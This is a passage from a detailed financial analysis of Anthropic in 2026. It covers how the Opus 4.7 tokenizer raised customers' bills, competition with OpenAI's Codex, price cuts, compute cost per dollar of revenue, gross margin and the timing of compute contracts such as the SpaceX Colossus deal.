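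Splitting revenue by the age of the model would not separate the two effects. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in early February and Opus 4.7 on April 16, so a customer who always used the newest Opus never ran a model more than about eleven weeks old during the second quarter. When existing customers switch to a new model, all their spending counts as revenue from that model, even if they would have spent as much on the old one. So a high share of revenue from recent models may only mean that customers upgrade quickly.

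The third quarter is a better test, because growth slowed from 144 percent to 47 percent. Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown to a period when Claude was weaker in practice than its rivals. He writes that people disliked Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5, while OpenAI's Astra was impressive. Opus 4.7 does not fit this explanation well, because it was available for most of the second quarter, when revenue more than doubled.

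Price cuts explain only a little of the slowdown. Anthropic estimated that the cuts reduced revenue by about $600 million from the second quarter to the third. Adding that back would raise third-quarter growth to 52 percent. Mowshowitz also mentions claims that AI use falls in the summer. Demand probably depends on model quality, but one slow quarter with several possible causes isn't enough to tell how strongly.

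### Competition with OpenAI's Codex

OpenAI released Codex, a command-line coding agent, in April 2025, two months after the preview of Claude Code, and added a cloud version in May. By early 2026, Sacra estimated annual revenue of $2.5 billion for Claude Code, $2 billion for Cursor and $1 billion for Codex.

A programmer can use both Claude Code and Codex. In the same 30 days, Willison used $1,199.79 worth of tokens in Claude Code and $980.37 worth in Codex. According to Sacra, companies also often buy from both Anthropic and OpenAI, and move work between them as new releases change which model is better at a given task.

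Because Anthropic charges by the token, those moves affect its revenue quickly. If a business pays a fixed price for a year, Anthropic keeps the money even if the programmers switch to Codex. On the current Enterprise plan, it keeps only the $20 monthly fee for each seat and loses the token charges as soon as the work moves. OpenAI switched its business customers to token-based prices for Codex in April 2026, so it faces the same risk when customers leave Codex.

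Anthropic seems to have had the advantage over OpenAI in the second quarter. Axios reported that in April Anthropic passed OpenAI in the number of business customers for the first time, according to data from Ramp, a company that handles business spending. The count covers all products, not just coding agents, and does not show whether Anthropic's new customers had left OpenAI, had added a second supplier or were buying AI for the first time.

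By late summer there were signs of a shift from Anthropic to OpenAI. In the week to August 18, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna ranked third by tokens processed on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, while Claude Opus 5 ranked ninth. Sacra, which reported the ranking, links it to OpenAI's price cuts. OpenRouter warns that token counts don't translate directly into spending. Mowshowitz's account of a difficult third quarter for Anthropic also suggests a shift. Neither source gives the number of customers who switched from Claude Code to Codex.

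The named examples of companies leaving are less direct. Microsoft began cancelling Claude Code licences before its financial year ended on June 30, but it steered its engineers towards its own Copilot tool rather than Codex. Sources told The Verge that saving money was also a reason. Spellbook, which sells contract-review software, moved much of its model spending to OpenAI after Anthropic launched a competing legal product, according to a Forbes report that Sacra cites. Cursor has a similar reason to look elsewhere, because it pays Anthropic for models while competing with Claude Code. It built its Composer 2.5 model on Kimi K2.5, an openly available model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

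## Token prices and the Opus 4.7 tokenizer

Anthropic released Opus 4.7 on April 16, 2026, about two weeks into the forecast quarter, at the same price per token as Opus 4.6. The new model's tokenizer split most text into more tokens, so a customer who sent the same documents and got back the same answers paid more. Part of the second quarter's revenue growth may therefore have come from higher bills for the same work.

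### How a tokenizer splits text

A language model processes text as numbers. Its tokenizer splits the text into fragments, called tokens, from a fixed list and passes the model the number of each one. Developers build the list from a large sample of text. Common words usually get their own token, while the tokenizer splits rarer words into several. PitchBook's *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price* (2026) puts a token at roughly three to four characters.

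Tokenizers with different token lists can give different counts for the same text. If one list contains every word of "The refunds were recalculated", the sentence is four tokens. If another list lacks "refunds" and "recalculated", and the tokenizer builds them from "refund", "s", "re" and "calculated", the sentence is six tokens. Smaller pieces may help a model, because "refund" and "refunds" then share a token and the model can apply what it learns about one to the other. Anthropic hasn't explained its tokenizer's design in that much detail.

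The basic bill for metered use is:

**input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price**

Output tokens cost five times as much as input tokens on the Opus models. PitchBook attributes the gap to how models run rather than to profit margins, since a model can read many tokens at once but has to write them one by one. Text that the model reads from the cache is charged at a lower price. The total cost depends on these prices and on the number of tokens, and the tokenizer affects both the input and output counts.

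### Anthropic's figures and outside measurements

Anthropic kept Opus 4.6's prices of $5 and $25 per million tokens for Opus 4.7, according to its release announcement, *Claude Opus 4.7*. *Claude Model Pricing* (2026), Anthropic's price list dated May 12, shows that the two models also cost the same for cached text and for batch jobs, which run at half price.

Anthropic warned in the announcement that the same input could produce 1.0 to 1.35 times as many tokens, depending on the type of content, but didn't list where each type fell in that range. Its current documentation, *Pricing*, gives a single figure of approximately 30 percent more tokens for Claude 4.7 and later models.

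Outsiders could check this because Anthropic lets developers count the tokens in a text for any of its models. In *Claude Token Counter, now with model comparisons*, Willison (2026) found that the standing instructions Anthropic gives Opus 4.7 grew from 5,039 tokens to 7,335. His later *What's new in Claude Sonnet 5* (2026) compares token counts for translations of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and a long Python file. Another developer, Abhishek Ray, measured material from Claude Code, and The Decoder's *First token counts reveal Opus 4.7 costs significantly more than 4.6* summarizes his results.

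| Text | Extra tokens with Opus 4.7 | Measured by |
|---|---|---|
| Universal Declaration, Chinese | 1% | Willison |
| 30-page PDF | 8% | Willison |
| Python code, 4,279 lines | 28% | Willison |
| Claude Code material, average | 32.5% | Ray |
| Universal Declaration, Spanish | 33% | Willison |
| Universal Declaration, English | 42% | Willison |
| Opus 4.7's standing instructions | 46% | Willison |
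| Technical documentation | 47% | Ray |

Several of these results, including results for ordinary English prose, exceed Anthropic's upper limit of 35 percent. Ray found that token counts rose more for code than for prose, while Willison found that they rose less for his Python file than for his English text. They tested so few documents that the difference may just reflect which ones they chose.

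Willison also found that one large screenshot took three times as many tokens, but this was because Opus 4.7 can read images at a higher resolution, not because of the tokenizer. A small image took almost the same number of tokens as before.

### How the bill changes

Suppose a job takes 100,000 input tokens and 10,000 output tokens with Opus 4.6. The input costs 50 cents and the output 25 cents. If the same text takes 30 percent more tokens with Opus 4.7, the bill rises by 30 percent, although the list price is the same.

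| | Input tokens | Output tokens | Bill | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 100,000 | 10,000 | $0.75 | |
| Opus 4.7, same text | 130,000 | 13,000 | $0.98 | +30% |
| Opus 4.7, 40% less output | 130,000 | 7,800 | $0.85 | +13% |
| Opus 4.7, twice as much output | 130,000 | 26,000 | $1.30 | +73% |

A shorter answer offsets some of the added cost, but in this example the output would have to shrink by 69 percent to bring the bill back to 75 cents.

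The last row shows the possible effect of more thinking. The model writes out its reasoning before it answers, and that reasoning counts as output. An effort setting controls how much it writes. According to Anthropic, Opus 4.7 thinks more than its predecessor at the higher settings, especially late in a long agent task. The company also raised the default in Claude Code to a new level called "xhigh", the second highest. *Best practices for using Claude Opus 4.7 with Claude Code* recommends keeping that default, though programmers could lower their bills by choosing less effort.

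Caching reduces the extra cost in dollars. If the model reads 90 percent of the input from the cache at a tenth of the price, the job costs about 35 cents with Opus 4.6 and 45 cents with Opus 4.7, excluding the charge for storing the text. The customer pays 10 cents more, instead of the 23 cents more it would pay without caching. The increase is still 30 percent, because the number of cached tokens grows by the same proportion as the rest. The percentage falls only if a larger share of the text comes from the cache than before.

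#### What customers actually paid

The best evidence on real bills comes from *Opus 4.7's New Tokenizer*, Summerville's study of more than a million requests from OpenRouter users who had switched from Opus 4.6 to 4.7. OpenRouter counts text in its own unchanging unit as well as in Claude's tokens, so Summerville could compare the cost of equal amounts of text. Claude's token counts rose by 32 to 45 percent. Costs rose by 12 to 27 percent, except for prompts below 2,000 tokens, where they fell by 1.6 percent because the typical answer was 62 percent shorter.

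Summerville says caching offset much of the increase on long prompts. For the longest prompts, tokens rose by 33 percent and cost by 15 percent, so the average price per token fell by about 13 percent. Since the list price stayed the same, more of the text probably came from the cache. Users may have been working in longer sessions, in which case the saving came from how they used the model.

Jellyfish's *The Opus 4.7 Tokenizer Tax* reports a similar result. The company, which analyses the work of software teams, followed 17,000 Claude Code users who switched to Opus 4.7 and found that their costs rose by an average of 17 percent. Its statistical model adjusted for the amount and kind of work each programmer did, so this is the closest available estimate of the change in cost for a given amount of coding. It can't show whether the work got better.

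Two other figures that circulated in April are weaker. Ray estimated that the cost of a sample 80-turn session would rise from $6.65 to between $7.86 and $8.76. A website that collected 483 comparisons from volunteers found that tokens and cost both rose 37.4 percent. The equal increases suggest that the site repriced the same text rather than recording what people spent after switching.

### A hidden price rise or a better model

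Jellyfish wrote that Anthropic had "quietly raised Opus prices by changing the tokenizer, not the price tag". This is a fair description for metered customers who wanted the same work done. OpenRouter's users and Jellyfish's both paid more, by similar percentages.

"Quietly" is more debatable. *Claude Opus 4.7's New Tokenizer Made Your Bill 12–27% Bigger*, a guide for users, describes the warning as buried in the documentation. Anthropic also put the warning in the release announcement, but near the end, well below the statement that the price had not changed. The range given in the warning was too low for much English text. Metered customers could also stay on Opus 4.6, which kept the old tokenizer and was still on the May price list at the old rates.

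Anthropic argues in its defence that customers should look at the cost of a finished task. A model that reads more tokens can still be cheaper if it makes fewer mistakes and needs fewer attempts. Anthropic reported that Opus 4.7 used tokens more efficiently than Opus 4.6 at every effort level on an internal coding test. The model worked alone from a single instruction in that test, and the company cautioned that results might differ for interactive coding. The Jellyfish figures suggest that they did differ, at least on cost.

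Opus 4.5 shows that the argument can hold. According to Jellyfish, the venture investor Tunguz calculated that Opus 4.5 needed 76 percent fewer tokens than the cheaper Sonnet model to reach the same result. Although Opus cost two thirds more per token, the result cost 60 percent less. He expects costs to follow a sawtooth pattern, rising with a better model and then falling as efficiency improves.

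Nobody outside Anthropic has published a comparable figure for finished work with Opus 4.7. Ray tested whether the model followed instructions better and found an improvement of five percentage points, or about one prompt in his 20-prompt test.

### Subscribers

A person on a monthly plan pays the same price with either tokenizer, but the plan limits how much they can use Claude. If Anthropic measures that limit in tokens, a 30 percent increase in token count means the plan covers only 77 percent as much text. A programmer who used to reach the limit after five hours of steady work would reach it in less than four.

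Anthropic seems to have compensated for this. Tunguz reports that Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, acknowledged that the company had raised the limits "to make up for it". If the increase was large enough, subscribers lost nothing, and Anthropic processed more tokens for the same monthly fee. In that case, the change could increase subscription revenue only if people still reached their limits and bought a larger plan or extra usage.

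Employees on the current Enterprise plan belong with the metered customers here, because their employers pay for tokens on top of the seat fee.

### What it may have added to the second quarter

Anthropic has not published its revenue by model, so the effect on the quarter can only be estimated. If metered use made up 79 percent of revenue in the second quarter, as it did over the first nine months of 2026, it brought in about $9.1 billion of the $11.555 billion. An unknown part of that came from models with the new tokenizer.

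If a job that used to cost $100 now costs $117, the extra $17 is 14.5 percent of the new bill. Applying that logic to the range of measured increases gives:

| Share of metered revenue from new-tokenizer models | Rise in cost for the same work | Added revenue |
|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 12% | about $240 million |
| One half | 17% | about $660 million |
| Three quarters | 27% | about $1.5 billion |

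The shares are guesses. The highest is probably too high, since Opus 4.7 was not on sale for the first 15 days of the quarter and Anthropic's cheaper models used the old tokenizer until the last day of June. The middle estimate would account for just under a tenth of the $6.8 billion increase in revenue from the first quarter to the second. Even under the highest estimate, most of the growth would have come from other causes.

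Revenue beat the $10.9 billion forecast by almost exactly the middle estimate, but that is a coincidence. Customers had been using Opus 4.7 for over a month when the forecast leaked, so Anthropic could already see the higher bills and had good reason to include them in the forecast.

The profit from the change is even harder to estimate, because processing more tokens also takes more compute. A better estimate would need Anthropic's weekly token counts and revenue for each model, which would show how quickly customers switched. It would also need to account for customers who responded to higher bills by using Claude less, lowering the effort setting or staying on Opus 4.6, all of which would reduce the gain.

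### Price cuts from the summer on

Anthropic brought the new tokenizer to its mid-priced line with Sonnet 5 on June 30. It planned to charge $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens until the end of August, then return to Sonnet 4.6's prices of $3 and $15. Willison called the tokenizer change effectively a 30 percent price increase once the discount ended. On July 30 OpenAI cut the price of its small GPT-5.6 Luna model by 80 percent, according to the timeline in Woolf's *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%* (2026). Less than two weeks later Anthropic made Sonnet 5's lower price permanent. It gave no reason, according to The Stack's *Anthropic follows OpenAI with frontier model price cuts*, but the timing suggests competition played a part.

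The tokenizer offset more than half of that price cut. Text that cost $3 to read with Sonnet 4.6 costs about $2.60 with Sonnet 5, a saving of 13 percent, although the list price fell by 33 percent. At the price Anthropic had planned for September, the same text would have cost $3.90.

On September 1, Anthropic released Fable 5.1, which costs more than Opus. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that the base price stayed at $10 and $50. Anthropic cut the price of cached reading from $1.00 to $0.25 per million tokens. According to Forkast, the company put the typical saving at about 25 percent, and at up to 45 percent for agents.

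#### The $600 million reduction

In the amended prospectus, Anthropic estimated that lower prices cost it about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, quotes the company as attributing the decrease to "price reductions introduced as part of new model versions and contractual discounts". The figure includes both cuts to the public price list and special terms for individual customers, which Anthropic did not separate.

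EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Customers It Flagged Accounted for 5% to 7% of Revenue* (2026) confirms the amount but reverses the relationship, reporting that higher usage "partly offset" the price cuts. Revenue rose by $5.4 billion between the two quarters, so higher usage and other factors must have added about $6 billion, ten times the revenue lost to the cuts.

If Anthropic measures usage in tokens, the tokenizer makes a customer who moves the same work from Sonnet 4.6 to Sonnet 5 appear to use 30 percent more at a price one third lower. The $600 million then overstates how much cheaper the same work became, because the extra tokens offset part of the price cut but count as usage growth. Similarly, the extra revenue from Opus 4.7 in the second quarter would appear as higher usage, not as a price increase.

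#### Opus 5.5 and cost per task

The cheaper Opus 5.5 came too late to explain much of the $600 million. Anthropic launched it on September 22, with only nine days left in the third quarter. *What AI slowdown?* (Nolan, 2026) reported competing releases from Anthropic and OpenAI that day. According to the prospectus, as Rijo quotes it, the model "reduced customer costs per task by approximately 40% compared to Claude Opus 5".

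Opus 5.5's list price is 20 percent lower than Opus 5's, down from $5 to $4 per million input tokens and from $25 to $20 per million output tokens. Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* also lists cached reading at 20 cents per million tokens, down from 50 cents for Opus 5. This second cut matters more for an agent that reads the same text repeatedly. With caching, the 30-call coding task from the previous section would cost $1.56 at Opus 5's prices and 97 cents at Opus 5.5's, a saving of 38 percent for the same number of tokens.

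So the 40 percent saving doesn't require the model to work much more efficiently, at least for agents. A customer who doesn't use caching saves 20 percent from the new prices, and any further saving requires using fewer tokens. Anthropic lowered the default effort for developers from high to medium, which should reduce token use, although the new model tends to think more per turn than Opus 5 at any given setting. Anthropic doesn't define a "task" in the published claim. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Puts Typical Token-Billed Claude Opus 5.5 Savings at 40%* (2026) describes the figure as the company's estimate for typical usage.

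Anthropic cut prices further after the quarter ended. In *Introducing Claude Haiku 5.5* (2026), published on October 7, it said its new small model costs about 75 percent less to run than Haiku 4.5, and it halved the price of cached reading on Sonnet 5.5.

Whether Opus 5.5 is cheaper to use than Opus 4.6 depends on caching. With caching, and with 30 percent more tokens for the same text, the coding task costs about $1.26 on Opus 5.5, compared with $1.56 on Opus 4.6 and $2.03 on Opus 4.7. Without caching, the same text costs 4 percent more than it did before April, because the lower list price doesn't quite make up for the extra tokens.

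## Compute cost per dollar of revenue

The cost of compute largely determines how much of its revenue Anthropic keeps. According to the May forecast, Anthropic spent 71 cents of each dollar of revenue on compute in the first quarter of 2026 and expected to spend 56 cents in the second. These figures are each quarter's compute and infrastructure expense divided by that quarter's revenue.

### What the share covers

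Anthropic's compute expense covers serving customers, training new models, and running experiments that may never lead to a product. Sacra warns that the ratio therefore doesn't give a gross margin, which counts only the cost of serving customers.

Anthropic rents nearly all its chips, so most of their cost appears as an expense in roughly the period when the company can use them. A company that buys chips spreads the cost over several years. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic's capital spending was only $482 million (Tully, *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, 2026), while its compute and infrastructure expense was $8.945 billion (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense*, 2026). The ratio is therefore a fairly complete measure of what Anthropic's compute cost in a quarter, though it leaves out payments the company has promised to make later.

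In the prospectus, Anthropic divides revenue by compute cost and calls the result "compute efficiency", so a compute cost of 48 cents per dollar of revenue becomes an efficiency of 2.08. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) describes the same figure as a little over two dollars of revenue for every dollar of compute.

### The forecast in dollars

A share of 71 cents on first-quarter revenue of $4.8 billion is about $3.4 billion of compute, compared with the $6.1 billion that the forecast implied for the second quarter. Anthropic was therefore telling investors to expect its compute bill to rise by $2.7 billion, or 79 percent, in a single quarter. The share could still fall because revenue was supposed to rise by 127 percent:

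**71 cents × 1.79 ÷ 2.27 = 56 cents**

The extra $6.1 billion of revenue was expected to require $2.7 billion of extra compute, or 44 cents per added dollar. The average compute cost per dollar of revenue falls whenever an added dollar requires less compute than the previous average, no matter how much total compute spending grows.

#### Why this is not a 21 percent cut in the cost of a token

The drop from 71 to 56 cents is a fall of 21 percent, and it is tempting to conclude that Claude became 21 percent cheaper to run. The forecast doesn't support that conclusion. The share has two parts:

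**compute share = (serving cost per token ÷ revenue per token) + (training and research compute ÷ total revenue)**

The cost of serving a token affects only the first part, and price changes can offset or exaggerate its effect. The second part can shrink without any technical progress, because when revenue doubles, the same training run costs half as much per dollar of revenue.

Two invented splits show how much this matters. Both match the forecast exactly.

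| | First quarter | Second quarter, forecast |
|---|---|---|
| **Serving cost stays level** | | |
| Serving customers | 25 cents | 25 cents |
| Training and research | 46 cents ($2.2 billion) | 31 cents ($3.4 billion) |
| **Training keeps pace with revenue** | | |
| Serving customers | 31 cents | 16 cents |
| Training and research | 40 cents ($1.9 billion) | 40 cents ($4.4 billion) |

In the first case, Anthropic runs its models no more cheaply than before and raises training and research spending by about half. In the second, the cost of serving customers falls by nearly half per dollar of revenue. An outsider who knew only the 71-cent and 56-cent figures could not tell which case was true.

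The new tokenizer makes cost per token a poor measure. If a text now takes 30 percent more tokens, the cost per token has to fall by 23 percent to keep the cost of processing that text the same.

### The filed figures

The prospectus and its amendment are enough to calculate compute expense as a share of revenue for seven quarters. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic, Amended*, put third-quarter compute expense at $9.863 billion, up 77.4 percent from the second quarter, so second-quarter expense was about $5.56 billion. Subtracting that from the first-half total leaves about $3.385 billion for the first quarter. First-half revenue was $16.286 billion, of which $11.555 billion came in the second quarter, leaving $4.731 billion for the first.

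The 2025 figures require similar arithmetic. In *AI*, a newsletter post on the prospectus, Parekh (2026) puts first-quarter compute at $2.51 per dollar of revenue. The second- and third-quarter figures then come from EconoTimes's half-year total and Sacra's nine-month total, and the fourth-quarter figure comes from the efficiency figure of 0.69 that Tully reports.

| Quarter | Revenue | Compute | Compute per dollar of revenue | Revenue growth over the quarter before | Compute growth over the quarter before |
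|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2025 | $0.38 billion | $0.94 billion | $2.51 | | |
| Q2 2025 | $0.79 billion | $1.39 billion | $1.77 | 109% | 47% |
| Q3 2025 | $1.38 billion | $2.05 billion | $1.48 | 76% | 47% |
| Q4 2025 | $2.04 billion | $2.96 billion | $1.45 | 48% | 44% |
| Q1 2026 | $4.73 billion | $3.39 billion | $0.72 | 132% | 14% |
| Q2 2026 | $11.56 billion | $5.56 billion | $0.48 | 144% | 64% |
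| Q3 2026 | $16.96 billion | $9.86 billion | $0.58 | 47% | 77% |

The row for the fourth quarter of 2025 is the least certain. Tully also writes that Anthropic collected 67 cents of sales per dollar of infrastructure cost in that quarter, which doesn't match 0.69. The higher figure fits better with TradeIdea's *The Compute Trap Behind AI Growth* (2026), which gives $7.3 billion of compute for the whole year, leaving about $2.9 billion for the fourth quarter. The latest two quarters are more certain because *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (Dina, 2026) also gives shares of 48 and 58 percent, based on TechCrunch's reading of the amended prospectus.

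Investors saw a compute cost of 71 cents per dollar of revenue for the first quarter of 2026 months before the public saw a figure, so that quarter can help show how the May forecast defined compute. The prospectus figures give 71.6 cents, which rounds to 72. Dividing the same expense by the $4.8 billion of revenue in the May documents gives 70.5 cents, which rounds to 71. The match suggests that the forecast used the same definition of compute as the prospectus, with training included. Only the first quarter, which was already over, can be checked this way, but Anthropic would have had little reason to compare its 71 cents with a second-quarter forecast of 56 cents based on a different definition.

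Compute expense rose in every quarter in the table, even when its share of revenue fell. According to Parekh, revenue grew 1,368 percent from the second quarter of 2025 to the second quarter of 2026, while compute costs grew 300 percent.

Compute cost per dollar of revenue fell most steeply in the first quarter of 2026, before the profitable second quarter. Between the end of 2025 and March 2026 it halved, from $1.45 to 72 cents, as revenue more than doubled while compute spending rose 14 percent. Each dollar of revenue added in the first quarter needed about 16 cents of extra compute, compared with 32 cents in the second quarter and 80 cents in the third.

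Compute cost per dollar of revenue has not fallen steadily either. Revenue grew by just under half in both the fourth quarter of 2025 and the third quarter of 2026. The cost per dollar barely moved in the 2025 quarter but rose by ten cents in the 2026 quarter, when Anthropic was adding compute much faster, about $5.0 billion of it on expensive short-term terms.

### Why each dollar of compute earned more

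Anthropic's quarterly revenue was 5.7 times as high in the second quarter of 2026 as in the fourth quarter of 2025, while its compute expense was 1.9 times as high. It earned three times as much revenue per dollar of compute as it had six months earlier.

#### Demand grew faster than capacity

This is partly because Anthropic couldn't expand its capacity as fast as its sales. Companies arrange a data centre's site, power supply and chips long before the first customer uses them. Anthropic told prospective shareholders that "the market for compute is intensely competitive" and, Forlini reports, warned that suppliers such as Google and Amazon might put their own needs first.

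In May, Dario Amodei said he hoped for "some more normal numbers" after growth he called "too hard to handle", according to Quartz. Anthropic also announced that it would raise usage limits using capacity rented from SpaceX, which was discounted for the first two months. The tight limits suggest that Anthropic had little spare compute, and some observers argue that it had bought too little.

A shortage explains why compute spending didn't keep up with revenue, but Anthropic still needed chips to do the additional work. If it added only 14 percent to its compute spending in the first quarter and more than doubled its sales, it must have earned far more revenue per dollar of chip rent. It could have done so by leaving chips idle less often, using less computation per answer, spending less chip time on training, or selling answers at higher prices.

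#### Fuller use of rented chips

Rented chips cost the same whether they are busy or idle. Suppose a group of chips costs $1 million a day and could bring in $4 million a day at full capacity. At 40 percent use, it brings in $1.6 million, so compute costs 63 cents per dollar of revenue. At 60 percent use, it brings in $2.4 million and the cost falls to 42 cents per dollar, even though the chips, models and prices are the same.

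It is hard to keep chips fully used because demand changes over the day. A coding agent is busiest when programmers are at work, and a provider that wants quick answers at the busiest hour needs capacity that it can't sell at night. Jobs that can wait help to use that capacity, and Anthropic encourages customers to submit them by charging half price for its batch service. Training runs can also use spare chips.

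The investment research firm 22V Research (2026) names the share of compute that generates revenue and the average token price as two of the main variables for Anthropic's future margin. It expects the share to rise and the price to fall. The quarterly figures are consistent with heavier use of chips in early 2026, although a large improvement in the models' efficiency would have the same effect on the figures.

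#### Cheaper inference

Batching, which means processing several requests together, also lowers the cost per answer on busy chips. To produce a token, a chip has to read the model's parameters, the billions of numbers set in training, from its memory. A chip that handles 50 requests together can read the parameters once and produce a token for each request, instead of repeating the read 50 times. The gain shrinks when the chip's processor becomes the bottleneck, and waiting to collect requests can slow the answers. A service with many customers waits less, so growth in demand can itself lower the cost of serving each customer.

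Anthropic also tries to run each job on a suitable chip. Forlini describes its "proprietary orchestration layer", software that distributes work among Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs, and Nvidia and AMD processors at several cloud companies. Anthropic wrote that the software took "years of significant investment to build", and that it keeps costs down and makes the company less dependent on any one supplier. This could plausibly save money, but Anthropic didn't say how much.

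In the coding task from the earlier example, caching reduced the customer's bill from $7.73 to $1.56, so Anthropic's revenue from the task also fell by about 80 percent. Compute cost per dollar of revenue therefore fell only if caching reduced the compute cost by more than that. It probably did, since Anthropic later cut the price of cached reading on Fable by three quarters, though competition could also have pushed the company to accept a thinner margin.

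A customer who moves from Opus to Sonnet uses less compute but also pays less per token, so whether compute cost per dollar of revenue rises or falls depends on which model has the better margin. A subscriber's monthly fee stays the same, so if Anthropic serves them with a cheaper model or a better cache, it keeps the whole saving.

Cape Fear Advisors quotes a passage from the amendment in which Anthropic wrote that short-term compute had "partially offset" its "underlying compute efficiency improvements" in the third quarter. These improvements may not mean that inference became cheaper, because Anthropic uses "compute efficiency" for revenue divided by compute, which busier chips or higher prices would also raise.

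#### Price changes

A price increase lowers compute cost as a share of revenue even when the amount of computing stays the same. The Enterprise plan's move to token charges is the clearest example.

The tokenizer had a smaller effect. It added about $660 million to second-quarter revenue, according to the middle estimate in the previous section. Without that revenue, the same compute bill would have been 51 cents per dollar of revenue instead of 48. The real effect was probably less than three cents, because the extra tokens also took compute to process.

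Price cuts, by contrast, raise compute cost per dollar of revenue. Adding back the $600 million in lost revenue that Anthropic attributed to lower prices would reduce the third quarter's figure from 58 to 56 cents, so the cuts explain about two cents of the ten-cent increase. That assumes customers would have used Claude just as much at the old prices.

### Gross margin and the cost of training

Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct costs of delivering a service. For Anthropic those costs are mainly inference, and an inference margin subtracts only inference costs. A company can have a high gross margin and still lose money if training, salaries and marketing cost more than the remaining revenue.

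In September 2026 the Financial Times put Anthropic's gross margin above 80 percent. *Anthropic expects a second adjusted profit as its IPO nears* (Dina, 2026) notes that this figure excludes both the cost of training models and the revenue Anthropic shares with partners such as Amazon. If payments to partners take 6 to 10 percent of revenue, the range Axios's source gave for the effect of net booking, an 80 percent margin falls to between 70 and 74 percent before training costs.

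Compute costs in the second quarter left Anthropic with 52 cents of each dollar of revenue, 28 cents less than an 80 percent gross margin leaves. The two figures are compatible because compute costs include training and research, which gross margin excludes. The difference gives a rough idea of how much Anthropic spent on training and research.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the AI industry, used reporting by The Information to estimate that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training and $2.7 billion on inference in 2025. Epoch AI derived the inference figure from a reported gross margin of 40 percent by treating all direct costs as compute. The two add up to $6.8 billion, about half a billion less than TradeIdea's total, which is reasonably close for figures that predate the year's final accounts.

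The table below puts everything other than serving customers in one row, and assumes that the 80 percent margin applied to the second quarter.

| Compute per dollar of revenue | 2025 | Second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 60 cents | at most 20 cents |
| Training, research and other uses | 99 cents | at least 28 cents |
| Total | $1.59 | 48 cents |

On these numbers, both parts fell by about two thirds or more relative to revenue. Serving customers used a little under 40 percent of all compute in 2025 and at most 42 percent in the second quarter of 2026, so a shift of chips from training to paying customers can't explain much of the improvement over this period. Anthropic might have made such a shift between January and June, but it has not published the quarterly split that would show whether it did.

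Anthropic reached its profit while nearly tripling its spending on training and research, as revenue grew about tenfold. The "at least 28 cents" comes to more than $3.2 billion for the quarter, compared with an average of about $1.1 billion a quarter in 2025.

This reconstruction combines two press reports that cover different periods and may define gross margin differently. For example, serving free users takes compute but brings in no revenue, and a company that counts this expense as marketing has a higher gross margin than one that counts it as a cost of service. Total compute expense avoids most of this problem because it is the same however the company classifies it.

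#### Whether training belongs in the margin

It makes sense to leave training out of gross margin because, once a model is finished, an additional customer adds to the cost of inference but not of training. If serving that customer costs 20 cents per dollar of sales, 80 cents is left to pay for everything else. At a 40 percent gross margin, 40 cents is left.

The objection is that a model doesn't bring in revenue for long, because customers can easily switch to a better one. If Anthropic stopped training, its costs would drop at once, but its sales would probably fall within months. Training is therefore more like a regular operating cost than the cost of building a factory.

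Both measures are useful, but investors can learn more from the compute share about whether the May profit was affordable, because Anthropic had to pay for training out of the same revenue. In the second quarter, Anthropic spent at most 20 cents of each dollar of revenue on serving customers, at least 28 cents on other compute, and about 44 cents on all other operating costs, including partners' fees, which left 8 cents of operating profit.

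A high gross margin can also attract competition. Parekh expects OpenAI to consider Anthropic's published economics when it sets its prices. If Anthropic had cut its prices by 10 percent in the second quarter and usage had not risen, compute would have cost 53 cents per dollar of revenue instead of 48. Revenue would have fallen by about $1.2 billion, more than the quarter's entire operating profit.

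## Compute contracts and when their costs fall

Anthropic's forecast profit depended on when the company's compute bills fell due as well as how much compute it used. A lab can sign a contract worth billions of dollars and record no expense until a data centre opens two years later. It can also pay a reduced price at first, then have its costs jump when the full price applies. Critics of the May forecast pointed to such a discount in Anthropic's contract with SpaceX.

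### From contract to expense

A lab that pays by use rents chips when it needs them and records the cost as an expense as it uses them. Reserving capacity for several years is usually cheaper, but the lab then owes the money even if the chips sit idle. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that Anthropic's largest cloud contracts work this way, though the company pays only as the suppliers deliver the capacity. Until delivery, the commitment is neither an expense nor a debt, and the company describes it in the notes to its accounts.

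Under US accounting rules, a contract counts as a lease if the customer controls a particular asset, such as a named building full of chips. In an ordinary operating lease, the customer spreads the total rent evenly over the term. If a one-year lease costs $10 million a month for two months and $22 million a month for the other ten, the total is $240 million. The customer records $20 million as an expense every month, although it pays only $10 million in each of the first two.

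A lease that covers most of the chips' useful life is more like buying them on credit, and accountants call it a finance lease. The customer records part of the cost as interest, which is deducted after operating profit is calculated.

| Type of contract | When the cost becomes an operating expense |
|---|---|
| Payment by use | As the lab uses the chips |
| Multi-year cloud commitment | As the supplier makes the capacity available |
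| Operating lease | In equal amounts from the day the asset is available |
| Finance lease | Over the lease, except for the interest |

Costs can begin long after a contract is signed. In July 2026, the data-centre company TeraWulf disclosed a 20-year lease to Anthropic of about 401 megawatts in Kentucky, with delivery between late 2027 and early 2028, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Anthropic would normally record no rent on that site in 2026.

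### The SpaceX contract

SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and satellite company, took over his AI business xAI in February 2026 and rents out capacity in its data centres. On May 6, Anthropic announced that it would take all the capacity of one data centre, Colossus 1 in Memphis, but gave no price.

SpaceX disclosed the price in its prospectus on May 20, the day the Journal reported Anthropic's forecast. According to the passage quoted in Willison (2026), Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029 for capacity at Colossus and a second site, Colossus II, with "capacity ramping in May and June 2026 at a reduced fee". Either company could end the agreements on 90 days' notice. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) gave the three-year total.

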